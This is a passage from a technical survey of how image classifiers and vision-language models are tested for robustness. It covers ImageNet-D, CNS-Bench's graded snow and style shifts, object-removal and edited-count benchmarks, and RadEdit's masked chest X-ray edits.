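Published results for newer models are scarce. In *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, an undated tutorial from the software company Voxel51, Sahota tested AIMv2, an image model trained to predict parts of an image and then its caption. AIMv2 scored 41.92 percent and CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 25.07 percent. This CLIP score is higher than the 21.61 percent in the original study, perhaps because Sahota let the models choose only among the classes in ImageNet-D. AIMv2's lead is large, but the version he tested is a bigger network than this CLIP and is unrelated to the models used to select the images.

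Recent vision-language models may also find the set easier because many no longer rely on the CLIP networks that chose the pictures. Among the models that Kisel tested, LLaVA-OneVision uses an image network called SigLIP and InternVL3.5 uses InternViT. Kisel tested them on relabelled ImageNet photographs, however, so those results cannot update the drops from 2024. (A dataset of paintings, sketches and other kinds of picture that Rusak (2022), in *ImageNet-D*, introduced has the same name, but its scores have nothing to do with this set.)

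### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

A set like ImageNet-D is good evidence that certain failures exist. If people can plainly see a bench in a swimming pool and CLIP labels the picture "swimming trunks", CLIP has failed on that picture, however the tester found it. Several similar failures would give a developer a reason to test whether CLIP relies on the water. But the set cannot show how often CLIP misses benches, or even benches in swimming pools, because the selection removed the pictures that CLIP got right.

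Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, distinguish between these two purposes. A tester who wants to improve a network looks for as many failures as possible, while one who wants to know its accuracy in use needs a representative sample. They show that one set of images can serve both purposes if the tester samples likely failures more often and corrects for this when estimating accuracy.

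In an invented example, a classifier gets 40 percent of 1,000 suspicious pictures wrong and 1 percent of the other 9,000. A random sample of 200 would contain about 10 failures. If the tester takes 150 suspicious pictures and 50 others, the sample will contain about 60, and the raw error rate will be about 30 percent. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives the correct rate:

$$0.1\times40\%+0.9\times1\%=4.9\%.$$

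Guerriero and colleagues' own method chooses pictures one at a time, favouring those on which the network has low confidence or that differ from its training data. At each step, it has a 20 percent chance of picking at random instead, so that it also explores the rest of the pool. In their experiments, it found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise.

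Such a correction can't be made with ImageNet-D alone, because every picture that even one selecting model recognised was excluded. Zhang and colleagues could have kept a random sample of the rejected pictures, had people check their labels, and recorded how many pictures were kept and how many were rejected. Testers could then have estimated every model's accuracy on the whole pool and still had the difficult pictures to study.

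Even that estimate would apply only to the prompts on the list, which gives a bench in a swimming pool as much weight as a bench in a more likely place. To estimate how often a classifier will fail in use, a tester needs a sample of the images the classifier will receive.

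## CNS-Bench: turning a change up gradually

In most of the tests described so far, a change is either present or absent. A test that uses only pictures of heavy snow can't distinguish a classifier that fails in light snow from one that fails only in heavy snow. Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench in 2025 to give semantic changes such as snow a scale of severity, similar to the five levels ImageNet-C has for pixel corruptions.

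CNS-Bench covers 14 changes, which the team calls shifts. Six are kinds of weather: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. The other eight are styles: cartoon, painting, pencil sketch, graffiti, tattoo, sculpture, plush toy and video game. The benchmark has 192,168 generated pictures of 100 ImageNet classes at six strengths from 0 to 2.5. The team tested more than 40 classifiers on these pictures.

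### How a slider adds snow

CNS-Bench generates its images with Stable Diffusion 2.0, using a word fitted to each class by textual inversion, as in ImageNet*. To control the amount of snow, it trains a small update to the generator's weights using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Each layer of the generator multiplies its input by a large matrix. LoRA keeps that matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the thin matrices could be 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000, which means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

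A strength $s$ then determines how much of the update the generator uses:

$$\theta^*=\theta+s\cdot\theta_{\text{LoRA}}.$$

At $s=0$ the generator is unchanged, and at $s=2$ it receives twice the update that it receives at $s=1$. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced such adjustable updates in *Concept Sliders* (2023). They train the update to imitate the effect of a phrase. As Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025), in *FreeSliders*, summarise it, the updated generator should predict the noise

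$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)+\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_+,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_-,t)\big],$$

where $c$ is a plain prompt, $c_+$ and $c_-$ describe more and less of the chosen property, and $\eta$ is a fixed weight. The bracket is the difference that the description makes to the prediction. After training, the update produces that difference from the plain prompt alone. CNS-Bench uses the class name as the plain prompt and a phrase such as "red fox in heavy snow" for the shifted one. (Dünkel and colleagues print the target without the subtraction, but they also describe the update as the direction between the two prompts.)

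CNS-Bench trained a separate slider for each combination of class and shift, 1,400 in all. Training took about 2,000 GPU hours, and generating the images took another 350. A slider trained on foxes can learn how snow lies on a fox, but it can also learn confounds, such as a thicker winter coat.

The slider is off for the first 25 of the 100 denoising steps because the early steps largely determine the layout. Pictures made from the same starting noise therefore show much the same fox in the same place, with increasing snow. The team also tried gradually changing the numbers that encode the prompt, but for some classes this altered the layout or produced unrealistic pictures.

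Every series therefore has its own unshifted image at $s=0$, whereas ImageNet* allowed comparisons only between whole sets of images. But like a reconstruction control, the unshifted image cannot reveal damage that appears only when the slider is on.

### What the strength measures

The strength $s$ multiplies weights inside the generator and has no physical unit. Doubling $s$ does not necessarily double the depth of the snow, and snow at $s=2$ may be a stronger or weaker change than a cartoon style at $s=2$. Each class also has its own slider, so the same $s$ may add different amounts of snow to images of a fox and a school bus.

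Ezra and colleagues found both problems in sliders generally. Concepts reach their limit at different strengths, and equal steps in strength often change the picture by unequal amounts. For a slider that makes a face smile, they tried strengths up to 16 and found that 8 was the highest useful one. They then spaced the steps so that CLIP's score for "smiling" rose evenly. This requires 390 extra pictures per concept and uses CLIP to measure severity, which is awkward when CLIP is also a model under test. CNS-Bench instead uses the same half-unit steps for every shift.

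Dünkel and colleagues checked whether raising the strength at least increased the shift. The shift, as measured by CLIP, grew in 73 percent of the half-unit steps. In the other 27 percent, either the shift did not grow or CLIP did not detect the growth. They also asked people whether they could clearly identify the shift. The table compares those answers with the accuracy of a ResNet-50, averaged over all shifts.

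| Strength $s$ | Shift clearly visible to people (%) | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 91 |
| 1 | 24 | 89 |
| 1.5 | 49 | 85 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 |
| 2.5 | 84 | 72 |

At $s=1$ the classifier lost only 2 points, but people could clearly see the shift in only a quarter of the pictures. The small loss is weak evidence that the classifier copes with light snow, because many of the pictures may show hardly any. The published visibility figures combine all the shifts, so they don't show at which strengths snow and cartoon style are equally visible.

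Even with an agreed visual scale, stronger changes would not necessarily be harder for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine vision-language models on images with low, medium and high severities of pixel corruption. One corruption, which imitates frosted glass, did the most harm at low severity and the least at high severity on both datasets. Human performance is another possible reference. Shen et al. (2025) used it in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* for pixel corruptions that increase continuously, and found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had shown.

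Semantic changes are still hard to control with newer image generators. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses these generators to make ordered series of images, such as a samosa that goes from triangular to round. The paper discards images with artifacts or unrequested changes, but still describes building a fully controlled dataset of this kind as a challenge.

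### Following one picture to its failure point

With a series of strengths, a tester can ask when a classifier first goes wrong on a particular picture. Dünkel and colleagues call this the failure point:

$$s_{\text{fail}}=\min\{s: f(X(s))\neq c\},$$

where $X(s)$ is the picture at strength $s$, $f$ is the classifier and $c$ is the correct class.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a red fox "red fox" at strengths 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, "Arctic fox" at 2, and "red fox" again at 2.5. Its failure point is 2, despite the later correct answer. The benchmark has no pictures between 1.5 and 2, so the classifier might first fail anywhere in that interval.

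A histogram of failure points over many pictures shows whether a classifier fails gradually or suddenly. It differs from a graph of error rates because a classifier can get a picture wrong at one value of $s$ and right at a higher one. Suppose a classifier first fails on 10 of 100 pictures at $s=1.5$ and on another 10 at $s=2$. It has then failed on 20 percent of the pictures, but if it is right again on 4 of the first 10, its error rate at $s=2$ is 16 percent.

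Failures accumulated gradually for snow, while most failure points for cartoon style were around 1.5. The slider itself may explain the sudden failures. If the picture changes from a photograph to a drawing between 1 and 1.5, many classifiers will fail there, even though the steps in $s$ are equal. The painting style gives better evidence about the classifiers, because the slider alone cannot explain why their results differed on the same pictures. The failures of DeiT3, a transformer with newer training methods, increased gradually, while those of ConvNeXt rose sharply at 1.5.

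### When "comic book" is a reasonable answer

Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the sudden failures on cartoons could also be due to "comic book" being one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A classifier may label a fox drawn in comic style "comic book", which the benchmark counts as an error because the correct label is "red fox".

The answer is wrong if the task is to name the animal in the picture, but the classifier was trained to choose one label for the whole image, and some of its training images were comic books. Two labels are defensible, as with the animals that ImageNet-E placed on a leopard background. Plush toys may cause a similar problem, since the benchmark includes plush versions of a giant panda and ImageNet also has a class for teddy bears.

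A classifier that labels a cartoon fox "comic book" may still recognise the fox and rank it second, while one that answers "teapot" has failed to recognise it. Counting the "comic book" answers, or removing that class and rerunning the test, could separate the two kinds of error. Dünkel and colleagues let the classifiers choose among all 1,000 classes and do not report how many errors were "comic book", so it is unknown how much that label affects the results.

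### Four tests for an out-of-class picture

In the example above, "Arctic fox" might also have been a good answer if the slider had turned the red fox white. Strong sliders often do change the object. The team examined about 18,000 pictures with snow or cartoon style. The share that no longer clearly showed their class rose from 0.4 percent at $s=0.5$ to 29 percent at $s=2.5$.

A filter therefore has to remove more pictures at high strengths, which is also where classifiers make most of their real errors. To reduce the damage that a CLIP filter does to difficult pictures, Dünkel and colleagues combined four tests, each with its own threshold:

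- CLIP compares the picture with "A picture of a red fox".
- CLIP compares it with "A picture of a red fox in heavy snow", so that snow alone need not lower the score.
- CLIP compares its image features with those of the same fox at $s=0$.
- DINOv2, an image network trained without captions or labels, makes the same comparison with its own features.

CNS-Bench sets the threshold for each of its four tests so that the test alone would remove more than 90 percent of the out-of-class pictures. The filter rejects a picture when two of the tests reject it. It removed 88 percent of the out-of-class pictures and 12 percent of the valid ones, while CLIP alone, as noted earlier, removed 90 and 36 percent.

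The invented example at the start shows how much this can change a result. In that example, a classifier is right on 90 percent of the unshifted pictures, and gives the labelled class for 720 of 900 valid snowy pictures and 10 of 100 out-of-class ones. Suppose each filter removes pictures at the rates above, and is twice as likely to remove a valid picture the classifier gets wrong as one it gets right.

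| | Valid pictures kept | Classifier's errors among them | Out-of-class pictures kept | Measured accuracy (%) | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 900 | 180 | 100 | 73.0 | 17.0 |
| CLIP alone | 576 | 72 | 10 | 86.2 | 3.8 |
| Four tests | 792 | 144 | 12 | 80.7 | 9.3 |
| Perfect filter | 900 | 180 | 0 | 80.0 | 10.0 |

Without a filter, seven points of the failure the tester reports are caused by the generator. Filtering with CLIP alone hides more than half of the real drop, because it removes 108 of the classifier's 180 real errors. A filter that removed valid pictures at random would not cause this bias, however many it removed.

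The team's own data show the same pattern. A ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures that passed the four tests stayed close to its accuracy on pictures people had labelled as valid. With no filter, its accuracy was clearly lower, and with CLIP as the only filter, it fell less than it did on the pictures labelled as valid.

The 12 percent may still give too good an impression, because people looked at only about 2,700 of the 18,000 pictures. The team counted the rest as valid because DINOv2 and at least one of three other classifiers recognised them and CLIP gave them a good score. By the team's counts, only about 1,100 of the 16,000 valid pictures were difficult ones that people had to confirm, so a filter could reject all of them and still remove only 7 percent of the valid pictures. The ResNet-50 results suggest this did not happen, but the error rate on difficult pictures would be more informative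 than the average. The rates also come from only two shifts and may differ for others, such as tattoos or sandstorms.

People judged 3 of 300 random pictures from the finished benchmark to be out of class, so few wrong pictures remain, but this check does not measure how many good pictures the filter removed. The team began with 420,000 pictures, in 70,000 series of six, and kept a series only if every picture in it passed. This left 32,028 series, fewer than half. Because each strength covers the same objects, a changing mix of pictures cannot explain a drop in accuracy. But the rule also removes the mild pictures in a series whose strongest version fails the filter, which leaves the benchmark with the objects that withstand heavy snow best.

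The remaining pictures are easy to classify. At $s=0$, ResNet-18 recognised 90 percent and ConvNeXt-L 93 percent, compared with 71.5 and 84.3 percent on ImageNet's validation photographs. Part of the gap comes from using only 100 classes. When the team repeated the snow and cartoon tests with all 1,000, a ResNet-50 started from a lower accuracy, but its average drop was about the same.

### Which classifiers lost the least

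To compare classifiers, Dünkel and colleagues used the relative error from ImageNet-C, with AlexNet again as the reference. For each shift, they summed the extra errors over all strengths:

$$\text{relative error}=\frac{\sum_s\big(E_{f,s}-E_{f,0}\big)}{\sum_s\big(E_{\text{AlexNet},s}-E_{\text{AlexNet},0}\big)},$$

where $E_{f,s}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ at strength $s$. The table shows the average over the 14 shifts. A value of 0.5 means that the shifts added half as many errors as they did for AlexNet.

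| Network | First stage of training | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | ImageNet labels | 0.574 |
| DeiT3-B | ImageNet labels | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet labels | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet labels | 0.790 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 0.926 |
| ViT-B | Labels from a larger ImageNet | 0.722 |
| ViT-B | MAE, no labels | 0.732 |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3, no labels | 0.669 |
| ViT-B | DINO v1, no labels | 0.636 |

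VMamba is a state-space model, which scans the patches of an image in sequence instead of comparing every pair. CNS-Bench concludes that state-space models are more robust than transformers and CNNs. But at the highest strength, VMamba recognised only slightly more of the pictures than DeiT3-B, 80 percent compared with 79.

The team also concludes that learning from images without labels improves robustness more than adding labelled images does. This holds for MoCo v3 and DINO v1, but MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden patches, did slightly worse than the ViT-B trained on more labelled images. DeiT3-B did better than all three label-free methods, although it has nearly the same design as ViT-B and learned only from ordinary ImageNet labels. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from comparing newer training methods with a weak baseline. The order of the label-free methods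 is also uncertain, because the paper's full list of models gives DINO v1 a relative error of 0.676, which would put it just behind MoCo v3.

Larger versions of DeiT3 generally did better, with relative error falling from 0.747 for the smallest to 0.582 for the largest. CNS-Bench attributes this to their higher accuracy on unshifted images, not to their size. A similar correction for unshifted accuracy puts ConvNeXt ahead of DeiT3, so their ranking depends on the measure.

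The ranking of models can also depend on the strength of the shift. With the painting style, ViT-B lost less accuracy than the other networks at low strengths but fell behind them at high ones. Averaging over all strengths would hide this change, and testing at one strength would show only the order at that strength. With the cartoon style, the order was the same at every strength. Rankings can also change with severity for pixel corruptions, as CNS-Bench found with ImageNet-C's contrast changes.

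Some of the smaller changes in rank may be due to chance. CNS-Bench counts two models as different when their error bars of one standard error do not overlap. If the two estimates were independent, equally good models would differ by that much about one time in six. The actual probability is lower because all the models are tested on the same images, but comparing many models, shifts and strengths gives more opportunities for chance differences.

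In the full list, the ten lowest relative errors all belong to versions of CLIP or DINOv2, the two model families used in the filter. The filter removes pictures in which those models no longer detect the object, so it may make them look more robust. CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on much larger and more varied image collections than ImageNet, which could explain their lead without any bias. Dünkel and colleagues deliberately kept ImageNet-trained models out of the filter, so the table above should be less affected by this bias. One could test for it by comparing the models on the pictures that people labelled, before any filtering.

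### Generated snow and real snow

If the sliders imitate weather well, a classifier should lose about as much accuracy on generated snow as on photographs of real snow. CNS-Bench tests this using *OOD-CV*, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, boats and chairs.

For *OOD-CV* (2021), Zhao, Yu and colleagues searched the web for photographs in which one thing was unusual: the object's shape, pose or texture, its surroundings, or the weather. They removed by hand any with several unusual features. Their ResNet-50 recognised 85.2 percent of ordinary test photographs and 69.2 percent of those with unusual weather. In the larger second edition, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), the figures were 83.9 and 71.5 percent.

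Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the same kind of photographs and made new sliders for the ten classes. The model scored 68.4 percent on the real weather photographs and about 95 percent on the generated ones up to $s=1.5$. Its accuracy on the generated images began to fall at $s=2$, most of all in fog, but even at $s=3$ it was higher than on the real photographs.

The team attributes the gap to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as low resolution, noise and partly hidden objects. Alternatively, the generated weather may be milder. Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 85 percent on ordinary photographs with no unusual weather, ten points below the score on mildly shifted generated pictures. If the two ResNet-50s are similar enough to compare, about 10 points of the 27-point gap probably have nothing to do with weather, which supports the team's explanation.

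That leaves a gap of about 17 points between ordinary photographs and weather photographs. Some of this gap could still come from other differences between the two sets, because the ordinary photographs came from existing datasets and the weather photographs from web searches. Removing photographs with several unusual features may not have removed blurry or badly cropped ones.

The generated weather is probably also milder, at least below $s=2$. In the main benchmark, people could clearly see the shift in only half of the pictures at $s=1.5$, whereas Zhao and colleagues chose photographs for their unusual weather and removed training photographs that looked too much like them. Both explanations probably contribute, but the published figures do not show how much of the 17 points each accounts for.

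The results for particular kinds of weather are even less certain. The original collection did not separate snow from fog or rain, so Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort the 500 photographs. CLIP classified only 24 as fog, so the 62.5 percent accuracy on those has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Some independent evidence suggests that the style-shifted pictures resemble real ones. Further training on a mixture of CNS-Bench pictures and ImageNet photographs raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 27.3 to 37.6 percent on ImageNet-R, a collection of real drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2 points. A comparison with unshifted generated pictures would show how much of the gain came from the styles.

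People could rate how heavy the snow looks in the real and generated pictures, and testers could then compare accuracy only on pictures with similar ratings. If models were still much less accurate on the real photographs, milder snow in the generated pictures could not explain the difference.

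## Edits that should change the answer: tests of multimodal models

The tests described so far change something that should not matter, such as the weather or the background, and count a changed answer as a failure. A model that ignored the picture would do very well on them. For example, a model that always answered "yes" when asked whether a photograph contained a cow would still answer "yes" after an edit added snow.

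The complementary test edits the subject of the question. Removing the cow, for example, changes the right answer from "yes" to "no". This test matters most for vision-language models and other multimodal models that combine images with text, because they have learned a great deal from text and can often guess the answer without using the image. The Decoder describes an extreme case in which researchers asked 200 questions about images they never supplied. Every model they tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in over 60 percent of cases.

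### Two rates

A tester therefore needs two rates. The correct-change rate is the share of answer-changing edits for which the model is right both before and after the edit. The unwanted-change rate is the share of nuisance edits after which the model changes its answer. The table shows both rates for four imaginary models that answer questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Questions about an object that the tester removes count toward the correct-change rate, and all other questions count toward the unwanted-change rate.

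| | Correct-change rate (%) | Unwanted-change rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 25 | 50 |
| Answers "yes" on originals and "no" on any picture with signs of editing | 100 | 100 |
| Answers correctly every time | 100 | 0 |

The model that always answers "yes" has an unwanted-change rate of zero, and the one that reacts to signs of editing has a correct-change rate of 100%, but neither can tell whether an image contains a cow.

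### Removing an object from a photograph

*BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) measured both rates on 500 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. To remove an object, a program outlined it with one network, widened the outline slightly, and filled the hole with an inpainting network called LaMa. If a photograph showed several apples, the program removed them all.

Inpainting often left traces of the removed object, such as a piece of a cat's tail or a shadow that the outline did not include. People sorted the results and either retouched the faulty ones by hand or discarded them. The finished set has 1,727 edited photographs and 26,118 picture-question pairs, with questions such as "Is there an apple in this image?"

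Moon and colleagues call the correct-change rate true understanding (TU) and the unwanted-change rate indecision (ID):

$$\text{TU}=100\cdot\frac{N(\text{yes}\to\text{no})}{N_{\text{removed}}},\qquad \text{ID}=100\cdot\frac{N(\text{answer changed})}{N_{\text{other}}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{removed}}$ is the number of questions about the removed object, and $N_{\text{other}}$ is the number about anything else. The table gives results for six models, with their sizes in billions of parameters. One of them is LLaVA-1.5; an earlier version of LLaVA did no better than guessing on ImageNet-D.

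| | Ordinary accuracy (%) | TU | ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13) | 74.9 | 24.3 | 6.4 |
| InstructBLIP (13) | 71.5 | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7) | 79.7 | 32.6 | 5.6 |
| InstructBLIP (7) | 82.0 | 33.5 | 5.2 |
| Shikra (7) | 84.5 | 52.7 | 5.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 (7) | 69.1 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

The six models had almost equally good ID scores, but their TU ranged from 11.1 to 52.7, so a test that measured only ID would have missed large differences between them. The larger InstructBLIP had a slightly better ID than the larger LLaVA but less than half its TU, because it answered "yes" both before and after the removal 84.4 percent of the time. Its TU was far below the 25 percent expected from coin flips, and two other models only matched that figure. Shikra may have done best because its training included the locations of objects.

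Ordinary accuracy hides much of this because "no" is the right answer to 68 percent of the questions. A model that always answered "no" would come close to mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy but have a TU of zero.

Some of the failures could come from leftover traces, since the shadow of a removed bicycle is some evidence for answering "yes". ID partly controls for this. General damage to a picture would also change answers about its other objects, and few of those answers changed. But a trace where the bicycle stood mainly affects the answer about the bicycle, so ID cannot detect it.

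Moon and colleagues also used CLIP to compare the object's region with the object's name, and the average score fell from 53.7 to 47.9 after removal. This drop is hard to interpret without the score for similar regions that never held the object. People's answers to the same questions would be the most direct check, but the main results do not include any.

### Five-legged animals and four-striped shoes

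In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked models to count elements of images edited to contradict common knowledge. They gave mammals a fifth leg and birds a third, added a stripe to the Adidas logo and a ring to Audi's, and altered flags, chess positions and game boards.

Gemini 2.0 Flash generated a side view of each animal species and then four edits meant to add a leg. The team inspected the results and kept one picture per species in which the extra leg was clear, which left 68 mammals and 23 birds. GPT-4o drew the altered logos, and the team placed the car logos on the cars by hand. The flags, boards and other abstract pictures were made with code, so no image generator could have introduced errors. The whole set has 1,392 pictures, counting the three sizes of each one separately.

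The generated pictures needed this inspection because image generators also tend to reproduce the familiar version. Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew four rings when the team asked for an Audi with five. *Blind-Spots-Bench* reports that in July 2026 AI systems still failed at tasks such as drawing a dog with five legs.

Vo and colleagues tested five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a sample of 66 unedited pictures. They averaged 17 percent on the test set. The "usual answer" in the table is the one that would be right for the familiar version, such as four legs for a dog.

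| | Correct (%) | Usual answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2 | 94 |
| Parts of logos | 6 | 93 |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9 | 89 |
| Chess pieces | 26 | 68 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2 | 93 |
| Optical illusions | 51 | 49 |
| Marks in a patterned grid | 22 | 43 |
| Average | 17 | 76 |

About 91 percent of the wrong answers were the usual answer. The illusions raise the average accuracy because they use yes-or-no questions and about half of the illusions are unaltered. Without the illusions, the models' average accuracy was 11 percent. In the patterned grids, the "usual" answer comes from the surrounding cells, not from general knowledge.

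The models could have reached their perfect score on the unedited pictures without counting legs, by always answering "four" for a dog. To find out what triggered the usual answers, Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 17 to 38 percent and usual answers fell from 76 to 35 percent, but other wrong answers rose from 7 to 27 percent. The gain in accuracy was only about half the drop in usual answers, which suggests that the models also count badly when they don't default to the usual answer.

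### Could people count the legs?

An extra leg drawn by a generator may be hard to tell from a tail or a shadow, in which case "four" might be a fair answer. Vo and colleagues therefore showed pictures of the animals to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. People who saw the edited pictures for 2 seconds counted correctly 94 percent of the time. Those who saw them for 0.2 seconds were right half the time, compared with 2 percent for the models. The 94 percent comes from only 80 answers, but ambiguity clearly cannot explain most of the models' errors on animals.

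The other subjects have no such check. The models counted correctly on 18 percent of the altered shoe logos but on less than 1 percent of the car logos, perhaps because logos on cars are small. People might also miss a fifth ring on a small badge, and nobody could count the lines on a Go board in two seconds. Ambiguous pictures are a known problem in such tests. *CounterCount* (2026), a newer counting benchmark, criticises a similar one, CDH-Bench, for including them.

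The choice of generator probably did not cause the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both gave the usual count for every animal drawn by Gemini's sister model. The models also did badly on the flags and boards, which no generator drew.

Editing traces are a bigger concern for the team's explanation of the failures. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features computed by the vision part of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier separated four-legged from five-legged animals with 95 percent accuracy, while the whole model answered "four" for 99 percent of the five-legged ones. The team concludes that the vision part detects the extra leg and the language part overrides it.

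But in the team's procedure, images of five-legged animals have passed through the generator twice and images of four-legged animals only once. The simple classifier may have learned to detect the second pass instead of the extra leg. The team could test this with a reconstruction control, in which they also send the four-legged images through the editor, with an instruction that leaves the legs unchanged, and then retrain the classifier.

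### Has the gap closed?

Vo and colleagues added GPT-5, which averaged 31 percent accuracy. It was right on 85 percent of the chess questions but only 5 percent of those about animals.

Larger gains came in 2026. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) introduced a family of models in February, and ByteDance published their scores on Vo and colleagues' test alongside those of competing models from 2025:

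| | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 58.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 |

On these figures, the gap has narrowed greatly for some models and hardly at all for others. However, ByteDance was testing its own product. GPT-5 mini also, oddly, scored more than twice as high as the newer GPT-5.2, so the settings may matter as much as the model. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects published scores, listed a later model, Seed 2.1 Pro, at 83.6 percent in October. Its list seems incomplete, because it ranks Seed2.0 Mini third and omits Seed2.0 Pro's higher score.

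A model could also score higher without getting better at recognizing what is in the picture. The test has been public since 2025, and every edited animal has exactly one extra leg, so a model could get all the animals right by adding one to the usual number. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 10 to 61 percent when Vo and colleagues gave it two labelled examples and a hint that the number of legs was unusual. That gain may come partly from better counting and partly from guessing. Including unedited pictures would reveal the guessing, because a model that always added one would also answer "five" for an ordinary dog.

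New results should include the share of original-edited pairs for which a model is right on both pictures, because separate averages do not determine it. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 78.3 percent of questions correctly on the original pictures and 46.7 percent on the edited ones. If each original has one edited version, GPT-5 may have been right on both for anywhere from 25 to 46.7 percent of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7 to 46.6 percent. Showing models the two pictures together helped many of them, but only partly.

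### Selective sensitivity inside a network

A tester can apply the same two requirements to a network's internal features, before it gives any answer. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *CI-JEPA*, use the term selective sensitivity to mean that the features should change more when relevant content changes than when a nuisance factor does. They worked with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns without labels by predicting the features of a hidden part of an image from a visible part. They added a second task, predicting how the features would change after an edit.

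If $Z$ is the list of features for the original image and $Z_{\text{CF}}$ the list for the edited one, the effect of an edit is the distance between them. The selective intervention ratio compares two such effects:

$$E=\lVert Z_{\text{CF}}-Z\rVert_2,\qquad \text{SIR}=\frac{E_{\text{semantic}}}{E_{\text{nuisance}}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the network reacts more strongly to the relevant edit. On photographs of flowers, covering the centre of the flower changed the features by an average of 4.42, compared with 3.48 for tinting the background and 2.83 for blurring it. The ratio is therefore 1.27 against the tint and 1.56 against the blur.

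The experiment was small and used one dataset of 8,189 photographs and three simple edits. Dutta and colleagues did not measure the ratio for an ordinary JEPA, so the added task may not have improved it. Accuracy at naming the flowers rose from 77.55 to 78.14 percent, a difference of about six photographs out of the 1,020 in the validation set.

The ratio also depends on how strong each edit is, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge. A larger patch over the flower or a fainter tint would probably raise it even if the network stayed the same. The patch also hides evidence without changing the right answer, since a rose with a covered centre is still a rose. A test closer to the five-legged dog would turn the flower into another species and compare the effect with that of a background edit that alters about as many pixels.

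## Medical images: comparing generated shifts with real ones

Hospitals need to know whether a diagnostic model will still work on a different scanner or a different group of patients, but labelled images from the new setting are often scarce. Generated images could take their place. Medical archives often list the scanner and some patient details for each image, so researchers can also compare a generated change with the same change in real images. A May 2026 study made this comparison for chest X-rays and mammograms.

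### When removing a disease also removes its treatment

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain, so the two usually appear together in X-rays. A classifier may learn to detect the drain instead, and then report a pneumothorax in a patient who has recovered. Testing for this requires X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax. These make up only 1 percent of CANDID-PTX, a collection of chest X-rays, and its test set has 16 of them.

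Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *RadEdit*, set out to make more X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax, using a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. But the model had learned the same association between drains and pneumothorax as the classifier. When they edited an X-ray with a prompt alone, as LANCE does, the drain disappeared along with the pneumothorax. A classifier that relies on drains would correctly answer "no pneumothorax" for the edited image, so the test would miss the fault. ImageNet*'s empty plates had the opposite effect, exaggerating the harm done by grass. A narrower prompt didn't fix the X-ray edits. In an example from the supplement to the paper's first version (2023), most of the drain survived, but the edit failed to remove the pneumothorax and altered the patient's heart and abdomen.

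The team's remedy uses two masks. The edit mask covers what has to change, here the pneumothorax, and the keep mask covers what must stay, here the drain. At each denoising step, the prompt $c$ affects only the area inside the edit mask:

$$\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)+w\,m_{\text{edit}}\odot\big(\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\big).$$

This is the guidance formula from LANCE with a mask added, and $w$ is 15. The program then restores the area inside the keep mask from a saved noisy version of the original, much as ImageNet-E restores its objects. Any part of the picture that the masks leave uncovered follows no prompt but can still adapt to the edit, which helps avoid a visible seam.

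### Three shifts and a second model as a control

Pérez-García and colleagues tested three kinds of shift. One was acquisition shift, a change in how the images are taken. To test it, they trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The classifier could succeed by telling the sources apart, for example by the markers that label the patient's left or right side. They then removed the signs of COVID-19 from the positive X-rays and left the markers in place.

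A manifestation shift is a change in how a disease appears in the images, including what appears alongside it. The team tested this with about 630 X-rays from which they had removed the pneumothorax but not the drain.

In each test, the team also ran a comparison classifier whose training made it less likely to rely on the shortcut. For COVID-19, its positive and negative training images came from the same source. For pneumothorax, it was trained on a different collection and was also trained to outline the trapped air. The table gives accuracy in percent.

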